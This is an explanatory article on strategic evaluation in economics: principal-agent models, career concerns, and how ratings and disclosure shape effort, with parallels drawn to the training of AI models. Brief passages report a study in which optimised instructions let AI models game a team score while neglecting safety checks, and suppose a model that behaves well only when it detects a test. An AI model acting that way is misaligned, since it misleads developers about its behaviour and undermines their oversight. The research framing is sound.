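# Strategic evaluation and feedback: how being assessed changes effort and honesty

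## What happens when an evaluation affects what it measures?

Strategic evaluation is the assessment of someone who knows they will be assessed and can act on that knowledge. A pupil revises for the exam she expects, and a salesman paces his work by the monthly target. Their results depend partly on their ability and partly on how they responded to the scoring rule. Economists have studied this dependence since the 1970s, mostly as principal–agent theory. Bengt Holmström, whose models remain the usual starting point, shared the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his work on it. More recently, researchers have applied the same models to AI systems, which developers train and test by scoring their output.

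An evaluation involves up to three parties. The agent is the one being assessed. The evaluator observes something about the agent's results and turns it into a score, a rating or a reward. The audience acts on the rating, for instance by deciding whether to hire the agent. Economics papers usually call the evaluator "the principal" and the audience "the market".

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) considers a school that wants its pupils to learn more. It cannot pay them to do so, but it can choose the grading rule. Employers see a pupil's grade but not her learning, and they offer a wage equal to the learning they expect from someone with that grade. The school can therefore motivate a pupil only by influencing what employers will believe about her.

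When a language model is trained, the model is the agent, the grader is the evaluator and the developer is the audience. The grader, which may be a person, a piece of test code or a second model, scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The developer looks at the model's scores on various tests and decides whether to release it. Unlike employers, who do not set school exams, the developer usually builds or picks the grader. Calling the model an agent means only that its behaviour depends on how others score it, and leaves open whether it wants anything. Developers are also agents when they are assessed by an auditor or on an outside benchmark.

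### The order of moves

Nearly all the models share one sequence. The evaluator sets a rule for how it will respond to what it observes. The agent, knowing the rule, privately chooses how much effort to make. That effort and luck together produce an indicator, such as an exam mark, a sales figure, or the share of test problems that an AI model solved. The evaluator applies the rule to the indicator and gives a rating or a payment. Finally, the audience revises its opinion of the agent and acts on it. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) uses this sequence for employees whose next wage depends on how their present employer rates them.

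The opening move requires commitment, the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it afterwards. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because once the pupils have sat the exam their effort is spent, and a kind-hearted school would like to pass everybody. Pupils who foresee this have less reason to work. Most models assume that some institution holds the temptation in check. Yildirim cites written personnel policies and the federal regulations that govern how US agencies rate their staff. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, suggests that a firm keeps even its unwritten promises about how it will judge people because it needs a good reputation in the labour market. Some evaluators could not commit fully even if they tried. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, observes that professors judge students on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance.

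The other standard assumption is equilibrium, which means that each side does what is best for it, given correct expectations of what the other will do. Suppose a school reports only whether a pupil reached a mark of 60, and pupils control their marks exactly. Nobody has a reason to learn enough for 75, since the certificate would look the same. Employers understand this, take "pass" to mean 60, and pay for 60. They judge every pupil correctly, but the rule has still determined how much everyone learned. In Xiao's general version, agents choose only the lowest of the quality levels that share a rating. Whether real pupils and employers, let alone AI models, have such accurate expectations is an empirical question.

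### Hidden effort and what it costs

Arrow distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the evaluator cannot observe what the agent does, typically how hard they work. A patient, for example, cannot check how diligent the doctor was. With hidden information, the agent knows something that the evaluator does not. A central planner may see exactly what a factory produced without knowing what it could have produced, and the managers have reason to understate that capacity because a lower target is easier to meet.

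Economists often use the insurance terms "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" for these problems. "Moral hazard" goes back to fire insurance, where insured owners may take less care or even commit arson to collect. In the theory of evaluation, it means the incentive problem that arises because effort is burdensome and hidden. The two problems can occur together. In Xiao's model, a pupil's effort is hidden, and she knows her own ability but employers don't. In Yildirim's model, nobody knows the employee's ability at the start, including the employee, so she cannot use her effort to signal private information about herself.

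A little notation helps. Write the outcome as

X = θ + a + ε

where θ is ability, a is effort and ε is noise, such as a lucky choice of exam questions. Effort costs the agent c(a) = a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. A unit of effort adds a unit of outcome, and the gain net of cost, a − a²/2, is largest at a = 1. That is the efficient effort, the level the parties would agree on if everyone could see it, and it creates a surplus of 1/2.

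In the simplest models, the evaluator directly observes the outcome they care about. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) separates that outcome from the indicator, a noisy record of it, such as an accounting system, on which a contract can depend. The distinction matters when an agent can change the record without changing the outcome.

Effort can have a cost for a language model in the accounting sense, whether or not the model finds the work tiresome. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, points out that checking a claim or inspecting a plan uses tokens, time and computing power, often for someone else's benefit. In the main version of Malenfant's experiments, a model that looks up a safety fact for its partner loses 0.10 of a point and gives up the chance of a local reward.

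### Contracts and beliefs

An explicit incentive is a reward that a contract ties to the indicator, such as a commission. Suppose the contract pays a fixed sum plus a share α of X. Each unit of effort then brings the agent α, and the agent stops where the next unit would cost as much as it brings, at a = α. A share of 1 would produce efficient effort. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, explains what stands in the way: the agent would also have to bear all the luck in X. If r measures the agent's dislike of risk, and everything in X other than effort has variance σ², the best share is

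α = 1/(1 + rσ²).

When rσ² = 1, the agent receives half of X and exerts half the efficient effort. The surplus net of the cost of bearing risk drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

This loss arises when effort is hidden, the outcome also depends on luck, and the agent either dislikes risk or cannot afford to buy the enterprise. Hidden effort alone does not cause it, because an agent who is indifferent to risk and has enough money could buy the whole enterprise from the employer for a fixed price and would then work efficiently even when unobserved.

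An implicit incentive works without any such contract. The agent makes an effort because good results improve others' opinion of it, which brings promotion or better offers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, note that these motives are particularly strong in government, where formal pay schemes tend to be crude. The pupil's future wage is an implicit incentive. A model's score during training is closer to an explicit one, since a fixed procedure uses it to change the model, but the decision to release the model depends on what the developer believes about it.

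Dewatripont and colleagues show that one condition governs effort in both cases. With the cost function above it reads

a = Cov(reward, evidence of effort).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. "Evidence of effort" is how strongly a given result points to higher effort (formally, the derivative of the log-likelihood of the result with respect to a). Effort is therefore high when the reward tends to be large for results that are strong evidence of hard work. If the reward is αX and the luck follows a normal distribution, the formula gives a = α. The two kinds of incentive differ in who controls the reward. Under a contract the evaluator sets it, whereas under reputation it is the audience's estimate of θ, which the evaluator can influence only by choosing what the audience sees.

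This difference limits where the best-known result in the field applies. Holmstrom showed in 1979 that adding a second indicator to a contract is worthwhile if and only if it carries information about effort that the first one lacks. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy indicator can meet the condition. His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can fail in a part that he maintains or in a part that he cannot affect. A record of which part failed lets the employer pay him more after a breakdown he could not have prevented, which gives him the same motive to work with less exposure to luck. Burglary insurance, an example from the Nobel lecture, is the opposite case. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss provides no further evidence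 about precautions, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

Holmström himself notes that this logic is odd. The employer designed the contract so that the agent would work hard, and in equilibrium she knows that he did. Yet the best contract pays him as if she were weighing statistical evidence about whether he had.

The principle has limits even for contracts. Holmstrom's proof assumes a risk-averse agent and an indicator that costs nothing to collect, and it shows only that the indicator has some value, which may be negligible. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle, within these limits, as the most robust result on moral hazard, and some have used it to test whether companies pay their chief executives efficiently, by looking for informative signals that the pay contracts leave out.

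When people work to influence what others believe about their talent, more information can strengthen or weaken their motive to work, depending on what it is about. Suppose employers see a pupil's exam mark and also an aptitude test from years earlier. The old test would be useful in a contract that rewards effort, because it helps to separate talent from work in the exam mark. But these employers pay for talent, and the more they already know about it, the less a good mark can change their minds. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the distributions, disclosing such a signal lowers effort. A report on how hard the exam paper was would have the opposite effect, because it makes the mark a more precise measure. Yildirim finds a related problem among colleagues with similar talents. If each prospective employer sees only its own candidate's rating, a rating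 that discloses everyone's output does not get the most effort out of the staff.

### Four ways to respond

In the basic models, the agent chooses only a. Real agents have more options, and an evaluator who sees only a higher score may not be able to tell which one produced it.

The agent can work harder, as the evaluator hoped. It can also put effort into whatever raises the indicator, whether or not the outcome improves. Holmström describes salespeople who, when they are far short of the month's target or already past it, move sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. In Malenfant's game, each AI model faces a choice with one hidden unsafe option that only its partner can look up. Malenfant ran a procedure that searches for instructions that raise game scores. For one frontier model, Muse Spark 1.1, it raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of look-ups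 fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value. Removing this pattern lowered success to 12.5%, and completely reversing it lowered success to zero. The 100% score was an accurate count of correct choices but a poor guide to whether the models would look out for one another's hazards.

A third possibility is to misreport what happened, by giving a false account or selectively leaving things out. In Atlanta, where schools were judged partly on test results, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Holmström attributes such cases to the incentive scheme as well as to individual dishonesty. In his model of manipulation, a stronger reward for the indicator increases both real work and worthless activity, so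 the evaluator does best to offer less than full-strength rewards.

Finally, the agent can behave well only while someone is assessing it. In Dewatripont and colleagues' version of the career model, the manager works in the first period, when the market is still forming its view of her, and makes no effort in the second, because she has no later judgement to influence. An AI model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could show the same pattern even if assessment had no end date. Its good behaviour in the test would be real, but the developer could infer little from it about how the model will act after release.

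## Why would an agent work harder for a rating alone?

In 1980, the economist Eugene Fama argued that companies often need no performance contracts to keep managers working, because managers worry about their reputation in the labour market. He gave no explicit model of hidden effort. Holmstrom (1999) supplied one in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first written in 1982, and concluded that Fama was right only under narrow assumptions. Economists call this reputational motive "career concerns", and most later work on it extends Holmstrom's model.

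### The agent's calculation

Take the outcome X = θ + a + ε again, and suppose the evaluator passes X on to the audience unchanged. For instance, a school reports exact exam marks to employers, who pay each pupil a wage equal to their estimate of her ability θ. Nobody, including the pupil, knows θ, but everyone agrees it is normally distributed with mean m. The noise ε is also normal, with mean zero.

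Employers cannot see how hard a pupil worked, but they can work out how hard someone in her position would choose to work. Call this expected effort a*. They subtract it from the mark, which leaves ability plus noise, and settle on an estimate somewhere between that remainder and the average pupil:

estimate of θ = (1 − h)m + h(X − a*)

where

h = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise).

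The weight h lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pupils differ a lot and the exam is accurate, and low when marks are mostly luck.

The pupil takes a* as given, because employers form that expectation without seeing what she does. If she chooses effort a, her mark will average m + a, and her wage will average m + h(a − a*). Only the term ha depends on her choice, so she maximises

ha − c(a).

If c(a) = a²/2, she chooses effort a = h. Employers expect this, so a* = h as well. If the wage comes later and she values it at a fraction δ of a wage today, she chooses effort δh.

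When ability and noise both have variance 1, effort is 1/2. When the noise variance is 3, effort is 1/4. Both pupils work less than the efficient level of 1. The surplus is therefore 3/8 in the accurate exam and 7/32 in the noisy one, compared with a possible 1/2.

The weight h works like a commission rate, except that nobody sets it and it responds differently to uncertainty about ability. In a contract, as Yildirim notes, unknown talent is another source of luck, which makes strong incentives more expensive when the agent dislikes risk. Under career concerns, that uncertainty gives the agent her reason to work. If the variance of ability rises from 1 to 3 while the noise variance stays at 1, effort rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If everyone already knows the pupil's ability, h and her effort are both zero.

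### Working to impress people who make no mistake

Since a equals a*, the pupil's wage averages m, the same as if nobody had worked. This must hold whenever the audience reasons correctly. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the general rule that the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing the evidence must equal the belief one holds now, because anyone who expected to revise upwards should already have done so.

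A pupil who stopped making an effort would lose more in wages than she saved in effort. Suppose average ability is 10 and h is 1/2. A pupil who does nothing scores 10 on average. Employers assume that she made an effort of 1/2, so they read the mark as 9.5 and put her ability at 9.75. She saves 1/8 in effort but loses 1/4 in wages. A pupil who doubles her effort to 1 gains 1/4 in wages, but her effort costs 3/8 more. Holmstrom compares the situation to a rat race, in which everyone runs at the expected speed because anyone who slowed down would look less able than they are.

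Whether working harder for a rating is wasteful depends on what the effort produces. In Holmstrom's model, the manager's effort produces output, and employers pay her in advance for the amount they expect. A pupil who crams material of no use to anyone gets no such compensation, and her effort is a pure loss to society.

This differs from the better-known theory of signalling, in which people who know they are talented do something difficult or expensive to prove it. Holmstrom's agent knows no more about her talent than her audience does. Her effort changes the signal the audience uses to judge her talent, which led Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole to call such models "signal jamming".

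### What happens as the audience learns

The motive weakens as results accumulate. If both variances again start at 1 and the agent cares only about the next wage in each period, the audience's uncertainty about ability has a variance of 1/2 after one outcome. The second outcome therefore gets a weight of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1), or 1/3, and effort falls to 1/3, then to 1/4 in the third period.

An early result also affects wages much further ahead. Heinsalu (2018) traces the effect period by period in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. With these variances, an extra unit of effort at the start raises the audience's estimate by 1/2 after the first outcome, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third, and so on, because each new result reduces the weight on the first. The agent's incentive is the discounted sum of these effects. Holmstrom's published formula starts the sum one period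 too early, so it includes a wage that the employer has already paid. The correction changes the numbers but not his qualitative conclusions. The last column below uses the corrected formula and assumes that the agent values each period at 0.9 of the one before.

| Period | Effort if only the next wage counts (no discounting) | Effort if all later wages count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
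| 3 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Efficient effort is still 1, so this agent works too hard for three periods and too little from then on. Eventually the audience knows her ability almost exactly and she has practically no reason to work. Holmstrom cites a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham that suggested younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same kind of job. He admits the evidence was not overwhelming, and it is evidence about effort only if people in the same job are about equally able.

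Reputation keeps motivating effort only if the audience still has something to learn about the agent's ability. Holmstrom therefore lets ability drift over time. Suppose that each outcome cuts the variance of the audience's uncertainty from 1 to 1/2, and a random change in ability then adds 1/2 back. The audience gives every new outcome the same weight, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 makes an effort of 0.82 indefinitely. If the change in ability has a variance of only 0.05, long-run effort is 0.64. Effort approaches the efficient level as the agent becomes more patient, and in that case Fama was right. This result also requires that the agent does not mind risk and that ability and effort simply add together to produce the outcome.

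### When effort and ability do not simply add up

The additive form matters because it means that effort doesn't change how much a result reveals about talent. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2025) studies the case where effort does change this. Suppose half of all workers are talented. Without effort, any worker succeeds at a project with probability 0.2. Effort raises this to 0.8 for talented workers and 0.4 for the rest.

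If the audience expects the worker to work, a success raises its estimate of the probability that she is talented from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/4. Working raises her average chance of success by 0.4, so it improves her expected reputation by 0.4 × (2/3 − 1/4), or 1/6. If being considered certainly talented is worth 1 to her and avoiding the work is worth 0.1, she works. But if the audience expects her to be idle, it attributes every success to luck, so her reputation cannot change and she has no reason to work. Either expectation proves correct, so whether she works depends on which one the audience holds.

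An employer can add a bonus for success to rule out the idle outcome. Gan and Li find that the cheapest way to do this is to offer identical workers different bonuses, without revealing who gets what. Workers offered the largest bonuses will work whatever the audience believes. Because the audience knows the overall policy, it starts to take results seriously, and smaller bonuses are then enough to make the other workers work too.

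Career concerns can also distort judgement. Holmstrom considers a manager who decides whether to propose an investment. Suppose her project has a 0.6 chance of success, the same as for the worker who works. Success would raise the probability that she is talented to 2/3, and failure would lower it to 1/4, so the expected probability is 1/2, where she started. If her wage is proportional to this probability and she dislikes risk, the project offers her a gamble with no expected gain, and she does better to report that she found nothing worth investing in. The company cares about the project's profits, but she cares about how much it will reveal about her. Holmstrom adds that the problem may be milder in practice, because managers may welcome the gamble if the market pays disproportionately for exceptional talent or if they know that it undervalues them.

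### Why more information can mean less effort

In the additive model with both variances at 1, the pupil's effort is 1/2. If employers also see her aptitude test from years earlier, which measures ability as precisely as the exam does, they have three equally reliable estimates of her ability (the average among pupils, the test and the exam). They therefore give the exam a weight of 1/3, and her effort drops to 1/3. It would drop further if the old test were more accurate.

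In a contract, the same test would increase effort. If the pupil's aversion to risk is r = 1, the best contract based on the exam alone gives her a share of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, because ability and noise together expose her to a variance of 2. Knowing the test score halves the uncertainty about ability, so the variance falls to 1.5 and the best share rises to 2/5. The informativeness principle holds here because the contract rewards effort, whereas employers in the career model pay for talent.

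Dewatripont and colleagues give general conditions for when publishing an extra indicator alongside an exam mark raises effort. They consider two questions for a given mark. The first is whether a higher value of the indicator improves the audience's opinion of the agent's ability, and the second is whether more effort makes a higher value more likely. Publishing the indicator raises effort if both answers are yes or both are no, and lowers it if the answers differ. Each answer must be the same at every mark.

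A high score on the aptitude test is good news about ability, but among pupils with the same exam mark, those who worked harder needed less talent to reach it and so tend to have lower test scores. These relationships run in opposite directions, so effort falls. If the school publishes how easy the exam was, effort rises. Given the mark, an easy exam is bad news about ability, and pupils who worked harder needed less help from an easy paper, so both relationships are negative. If half of the noise variance came from the paper's difficulty, effort rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second exam that rewards the same studying also raises effort to 2/3, because both relationships are positive.

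Some information that would be useful in a contract does not affect an agent's reputation. For example, the audience may see a rough record of the hours she worked. But it believes it already knows her effort, so the record does not change its estimate of her talent, and she gains nothing by improving the record.

Colleagues' results can act like the aptitude test. If two classmates have almost the same talent, employers can learn about each one from the other's mark, and effort falls to about 1/3. Effort is 0.40 if the correlation between their talents is 0.8, and about 1/10 in a class of nine near-identical pupils. Yildirim calls this reputational free-riding, and it gets worse with every informative colleague whose results the audience sees. Shared luck has the opposite effect, because employers can judge from classmates' marks how hard the exam was. For the same reason, Holmström recommends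 comparisons between colleagues in many contracts in his Nobel lecture, but warns that people may stop cooperating when their pay depends on outdoing each other.

Hiding part of an exam result can raise effort if abilities are distributed unevenly. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, ability is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and effort can add one point to the mark at a cost of 1/2. If employers see exact marks and expect no work, effort helps only a pupil with ability 0, who can then look like a pupil with ability 1. A pupil who doesn't yet know her ability would gain 1/3 on average, which is less than the cost of effort, so she doesn't work. If the school reports only whether she scored at least 1, a pass puts her in the same group as pupils with ability 5. When employers expect everyone to work, everyone passes and earns 2, but an idle pupil has a one-in-three chance of failing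 and earning nothing. She would lose 2/3 on average by not working, so she works. With smoother distributions, including the normal, exact marks produce at least as much effort as pass or fail.

### When the evaluator chooses how closely to assess

An evaluator can often reduce the noise, for example with longer exams or more thorough appraisals, but these cost money. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li (2025) study an evaluator who chooses how intensely to assess an agent but is wrong about the agent's ability, for example because of the stereotype that girls have less raw talent for mathematics.

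In the model, the evaluator and the audience hold a belief about a group's average ability that no evidence can change, but they do learn how productive the group's effort is. Effort now adds βa to the outcome, where β is this productivity, and the agent knows the true value of β. The variance of ability is 1, and the intensity of assessment is defined to equal the weight h, which is 0 with no assessment and 1 with a perfectly accurate one.

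To illustrate the loop in their simplest case, let the true β be 1, so that the agent again chooses a = h. Suppose the costs lead the evaluator to choose h = b/2, where b is its belief about β². The evaluator assesses more closely when it thinks effort is more productive, because there is then more to gain from motivating the agent. If all beliefs are correct, b is 1, so h and effort are both 1/2.

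Now suppose that society puts the group's average ability 0.12 too low. The results are better than it predicted. Since it will not reconsider ability, it credits the surplus to productive effort, and its belief settles where

b = 1 + 0.12/h.

Together with h = b/2, this gives b = 1.2 and h = 0.6. The evaluator overrates how productive effort is and assesses the group more closely than it should, and the agent responds with an effort of 0.6.

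There is only one such resting point, because the loop corrects itself. A higher b leads to closer assessment, which raises actual effort. With more effort, a smaller mistake about its productivity is enough to explain the same surplus of 0.12, so b comes back down.

If society instead puts ability 0.12 too high, the results disappoint, and it blames unproductive effort. The sign in the formula changes:

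b = 1 − 0.12/h.

Here the loop reinforces itself, because a lower b leads to looser assessment and less effort, and it then takes a larger mistake about productivity to explain the same shortfall. One resting point is b = 0.6, with assessment and effort at 0.3. Another is b = 0.4, but it is unstable. If the belief starts slightly above 0.4, it climbs to 0.6. If it starts at 0.3, the evaluator sets h = 0.15, and the resulting outcomes lower b to 0.2. The evaluator then sets h = 0.1, and the next outcomes push b down to the lowest value that society considers possible. If that value is close to zero, the evaluator practically stops assessing and the agent practically stops working. The same small error about talent can therefore lead to moderate or severe misjudgement, depending on where beliefs started. Echenique and Li prove that when society overrates ability, the number of resting points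 is always odd and stable ones alternate with unstable ones. They also show that beliefs evolving over time converge only to stable ones.

More intense assessment reduces the mistake about productivity in both cases. If assessment becomes 20% cheaper, the overrated group's stable b rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and the point below which beliefs collapse falls from 0.40 to 0.26. The underrated group's b falls from 1.20 to 1.16. Making assessment just 5% more expensive does much more harm, because the overrated group's moderate stable point disappears and only the collapse remains.

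Closer assessment does not correct the original error about ability. In the example, members of the underrated group work twice as hard as members of the overrated one (0.6 against 0.3), yet earn 0.24 less on average if the audience pays only for ability. If it also pays for effort, the gap can narrow or reverse, because the audience overestimates how hard the underrated group works. Echenique and Li therefore warn against treating a narrowing pay gap as proof that a stereotype has faded.

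They support the model with existing studies of scrutiny. In Shelley Correll's study, professors evaluating fictitious candidates wrote four times as many comments raising doubts about women as about men. Erin Hengel found that economics papers by women took longer to pass peer review than comparable papers by men, and that women put more work into their writing. These results fit the model's predictions, but reviewers who doubt women's ability might also scrutinize their work more closely, even without any belief about how productive women's effort is. Evidence that recommendation letters more often describe women as hardworking or diligent is closer to the model's mechanism, but it does not show that the letter writers overestimate them.

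One remedy is to require the same intensity of assessment for every group. With two groups of equal size, one underrated and one overrated by 0.12, the evaluator in the example chooses h = 1/2 for both, and everyone exerts effort 1/2. The collapse can no longer happen, because the group whose effort looks unusually productive keeps the common intensity from falling. This works only if the evaluator can tell the groups apart when it learns from their results. If it cannot, it treats everyone as an average member of the population, and when it overrates average ability, beliefs can collapse for everyone.

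## How much of what it sees should the evaluator publish?

A school that knows every pupil's exact mark can publish the marks, group them into letter grades, or report only who passed. Many evaluators publish something coarser than what they know. eBay, for example, keeps detailed records of each seller's service but gives buyers a simple signal, the "Top Rated Seller" badge. Grouping sometimes strengthens the agent's motive to do well, even though it withholds information that the audience could use. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) work out when this happens.

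Their model keeps the usual order of moves, and the audience pays the agent's expected value given the rating. For example, buyers who know only that a seller has no badge pay what the average seller without a badge is worth.

### Three results and three kinds of effort

Suppose that, at the level of effort the audience expects, three results are equally likely and are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the evaluator publishes everything, the agent receives these values as prices. If the evaluator pools the bottom two results, each earns 0.5 and the best still earns 2. The average price is 1 either way. Pooling can only bring prices closer together, not raise their average.

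The agent's incentive is the reward for each result multiplied by how much an extra unit of effort changes that result's probability, summed over all results. This sum is the covariance between reward and evidence of effort, which also determines incentives in ordinary contracts. Here, however, the evaluator can change the rewards only by averaging them across results.

| Effect of effort on the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 | Publish everything | Pool the bottom two | Pool the top two |
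|---|---|---|---|
| Raises results: −0.2, 0, +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Widens the spread: +0.1, −0.3, +0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Narrows the spread: −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.3 |

In the top row, effort makes good results more likely and bad ones less likely. Full disclosure gives an incentive of 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. Pooling the bottom two results lowers it to 0.5 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.2, or 0.3, because the agent loses less from the worst result.

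Research on a risky idea is more like the middle row, since hard work can end in a breakthrough or in nothing. Under full disclosure, the incentive is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. Pooling the bottom two results raises the price of the worst by 0.5 and lowers the price of the middle one by 0.5. Because effort makes the worst result more likely and the middle one less likely, both changes favour effort, and the incentive rises to 0.3. Pooling works by removing a penalty that fell mainly on agents who had tried, rather than by making the agent feel safer, since the agent in this model does not mind risk.

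Maintenance resembles the bottom row. Careful work prevents breakdowns but rarely produces exceptional results, so those are mostly luck. Full disclosure again gives 0.1, and pooling the top two gives 1.5 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.3.

But more effort is not always better. In this example, the incentive under full disclosure equals the value a unit of effort adds for the audience. An evaluator who raises that incentive from 0.1 to 0.3 gets extra effort that takes more to produce than it is worth, unless other people benefit too. Saeedi and Shourideh therefore recommend ratings that strengthen incentives this way for activities with wider benefits, such as firms' efforts to reduce their environmental impact.

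### The general rule

Saeedi and Shourideh state three conditions on how effort changes the distribution of results, and each has its own best rule for an evaluator who wants as much effort as possible:

- Under the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, a better result is always stronger evidence of effort. The evaluator should publish everything.
- Under the *expanding likelihood ratio property*, the evidence of effort weakens as results improve up to some point and strengthens from there on. The evaluator should pool all results below a threshold and publish the rest, which is lower censorship.
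- Under the *compressing likelihood ratio property*, the evidence strengthens up to some point and then weakens. The evaluator should pool all results above a threshold, which is upper censorship.

The thresholds can be found by plotting, for each share of the lowest results, how much a unit of effort reduces the chance of landing there. When effort widens the spread, the reduction is −0.1 for the bottom third, 0.2 for the bottom two-thirds, and zero at both ends. Under full disclosure each step up in price is 1, so the incentive is the sum of these heights, −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. A string stretched over the top of the plotted points runs above the point at the bottom third, at a height of 0.1, and touches the point at two-thirds, at 0.2. These heights add up to 0.3, which is the incentive under the best rating. The evaluator should publish results where the string touches the points and pool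 them where it runs above. With continuous results and fairly mild conditions, the best rule therefore never needs to randomise, because it either publishes a result exactly or pools it with its neighbours.

In one of the paper's examples, results follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal the agent's effort, and effort a costs the agent a²/2. Full disclosure leads to an effort of 1, the efficient level. The rule that maximizes effort pools the lowest 56% of results and raises effort to about 1.22, but the surplus falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If the standard deviation is four times the effort, the rule pools the lowest 75%.

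Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that these rules may explain why platforms differ. The delivery services Shipt and Instacart forgive some low ratings, which resembles lower censorship, while ratings on Airbnb cluster near the top, which resembles upper censorship. They do not test whether effort widens the spread of results for a shopper or narrows it for a host, and generous guests alone could produce the Airbnb pattern. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, finds that two simple schemes, pass–fail rules and quality assurance, are optimal under standard assumptions when producers control their quality exactly. But a school that wants to help disadvantaged pupils as well as motivate everyone may do best to pool marks in the middle, and an evaluator may also need to pool results when agents can inflate the indicator.

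### When effort changes what a result reveals

If the audience pays for ability, as in the career model, it also matters whether effort makes results more or less informative about ability. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) contrasts two tasks. On a hard task, idle people always fail, and those who work succeed more often if they are able, so effort makes the result more informative. On a mundane task, those who work always succeed, and idle people fail more often if they are less able, so effort makes the result less informative.

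Rodina proves that publishing everything gets the most effort if good results are evidence of both effort and ability, and if effort makes results more informative. If effort makes results less informative, there is always some cost of effort for which a noisy rating gets more effort than publishing everything.

A slightly altered version of his example shows how noise can help. A worker chooses low, medium or high effort, which lowers her payoff by 0, 0.19 or 0.51 and gives her a 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 chance of success. If the audience expects medium effort, its opinion of her is 2 higher after a success than after a failure. If it expects low or high effort, the difference is only 1.

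Suppose the evaluator publishes every result. If the audience expects medium effort, the person being assessed prefers high effort, which improves her expected reputation by 2 × 1/6, or 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 she loses by working harder. If the audience expects high effort, less reputation is at stake and she prefers low effort. Only an expectation of low effort proves correct. Now suppose the evaluator reports one success in seven as a failure. When the audience expects medium effort, this noise shrinks the reputation gap between success and failure from 2 to 1.5. Moving from medium to high effort would then gain her only 0.25, which is less than the 0.32 she would lose by working harder. Moving from low to medium effort also gains 0.25, but the added effort takes away only 0.19. She therefore chooses medium effort, as the audience expects.

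An evaluator might also use a more elaborate scheme than blurring results. Rodina considers one in which the evaluator randomly chooses how hard the agent should work, tells only the agent, and publishes a rating based on both that instruction and the result. The audience sees only the rating, so the agent knows something about its meaning that the audience does not. Such schemes can get more effort than full disclosure even where his conditions hold.

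### Ratings that build up over time

In the standard career model, where results are normally distributed and effort simply adds to ability, a school that gives only one exam should publish exact marks. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) shows that an evaluator with several measures, or several periods of results, can do better by combining them into one number.

Suppose an evaluator has two measures of a pupil, each with a noise variance of 1. One reflects only her effort and the other only her ability, which has a variance of 3. If the school publishes both, employers look only at the measure of ability, and she makes no effort. If it publishes their sum, employers cannot separate effort from ability, and her effort is 0.6 (assuming no discounting and a disutility of a²/2 from effort a). The best rating gives the measure of effort twice the weight of the measure of ability,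 which raises her effort to 0.75. With any more weight on effort, she would work less, because the rating would reveal less about her ability and employers would respond less to it.

Old results can serve as the measure of ability. A result from two years ago is good evidence of ability, but an impatient agent gave little thought to today's rating when she produced it. The evaluator can therefore subtract part of the old result from the new one, so that today's rating depends more on recent effort and less on ability.

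Consider an agent who works for three periods, values each at half of the one before, and has an ability with variance 7.5 against noise of 1. Each employer sees only the latest rating. She makes no effort in the last period, because no rating follows it. If employers could see all past results, she would make an effort of 0.56 in the first period and 0.23 in the second. The best scheme publishes the first result as it is and then, after the second period, publishes

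rating = 1.5 × (second result) − 0.5 × (first result).

Her effort is now 0.35 in the first period and 0.56 in the second, so the total rises from 0.79 to 0.91. An extra point in the first period raises her next rating by one point and lowers the one after by half a point. She still gains overall because the higher wage comes sooner. Hörner and Lambert connect this with firms' common practice of judging managers against their own previous year, which gives managers a stronger motive to do well this year, though it may seem perverse.

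They also prove, for continuous time, that the rating inducing the most effort is always linear, meaning a weighted sum of past results, provided the agent's effort depends only on the date and not on how earlier results turned out. Roughly, this is because with normal distributions, the motive to work in a given period depends only on how strongly the later wage moves, on average, with that period's result. For any complicated rating, a weighted sum of results can move just as strongly with each result but vary less. The audience then reacts more strongly to the weighted sum, and effort rises. Adding random noise weakens the reaction and lowers effort.

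When ability drifts over time, the best rating has two components. The first is the evaluator's honest estimate of current ability, in which old results fade as they become less relevant. This keeps the rating informative enough for the audience to care about it. The second is an incentive component, in which old results fade at the agent's own discount rate. For a patient agent, this component has a positive weight, so good work keeps raising the rating for a long time. For a moderately impatient agent, the weight is negative, so a good result raises the rating quickly but lowers it later. For example, if ability drifts back to average at 10% a year and the agent's discount rate is three times that, a good result raises the rating for about six years and lowers it after that.

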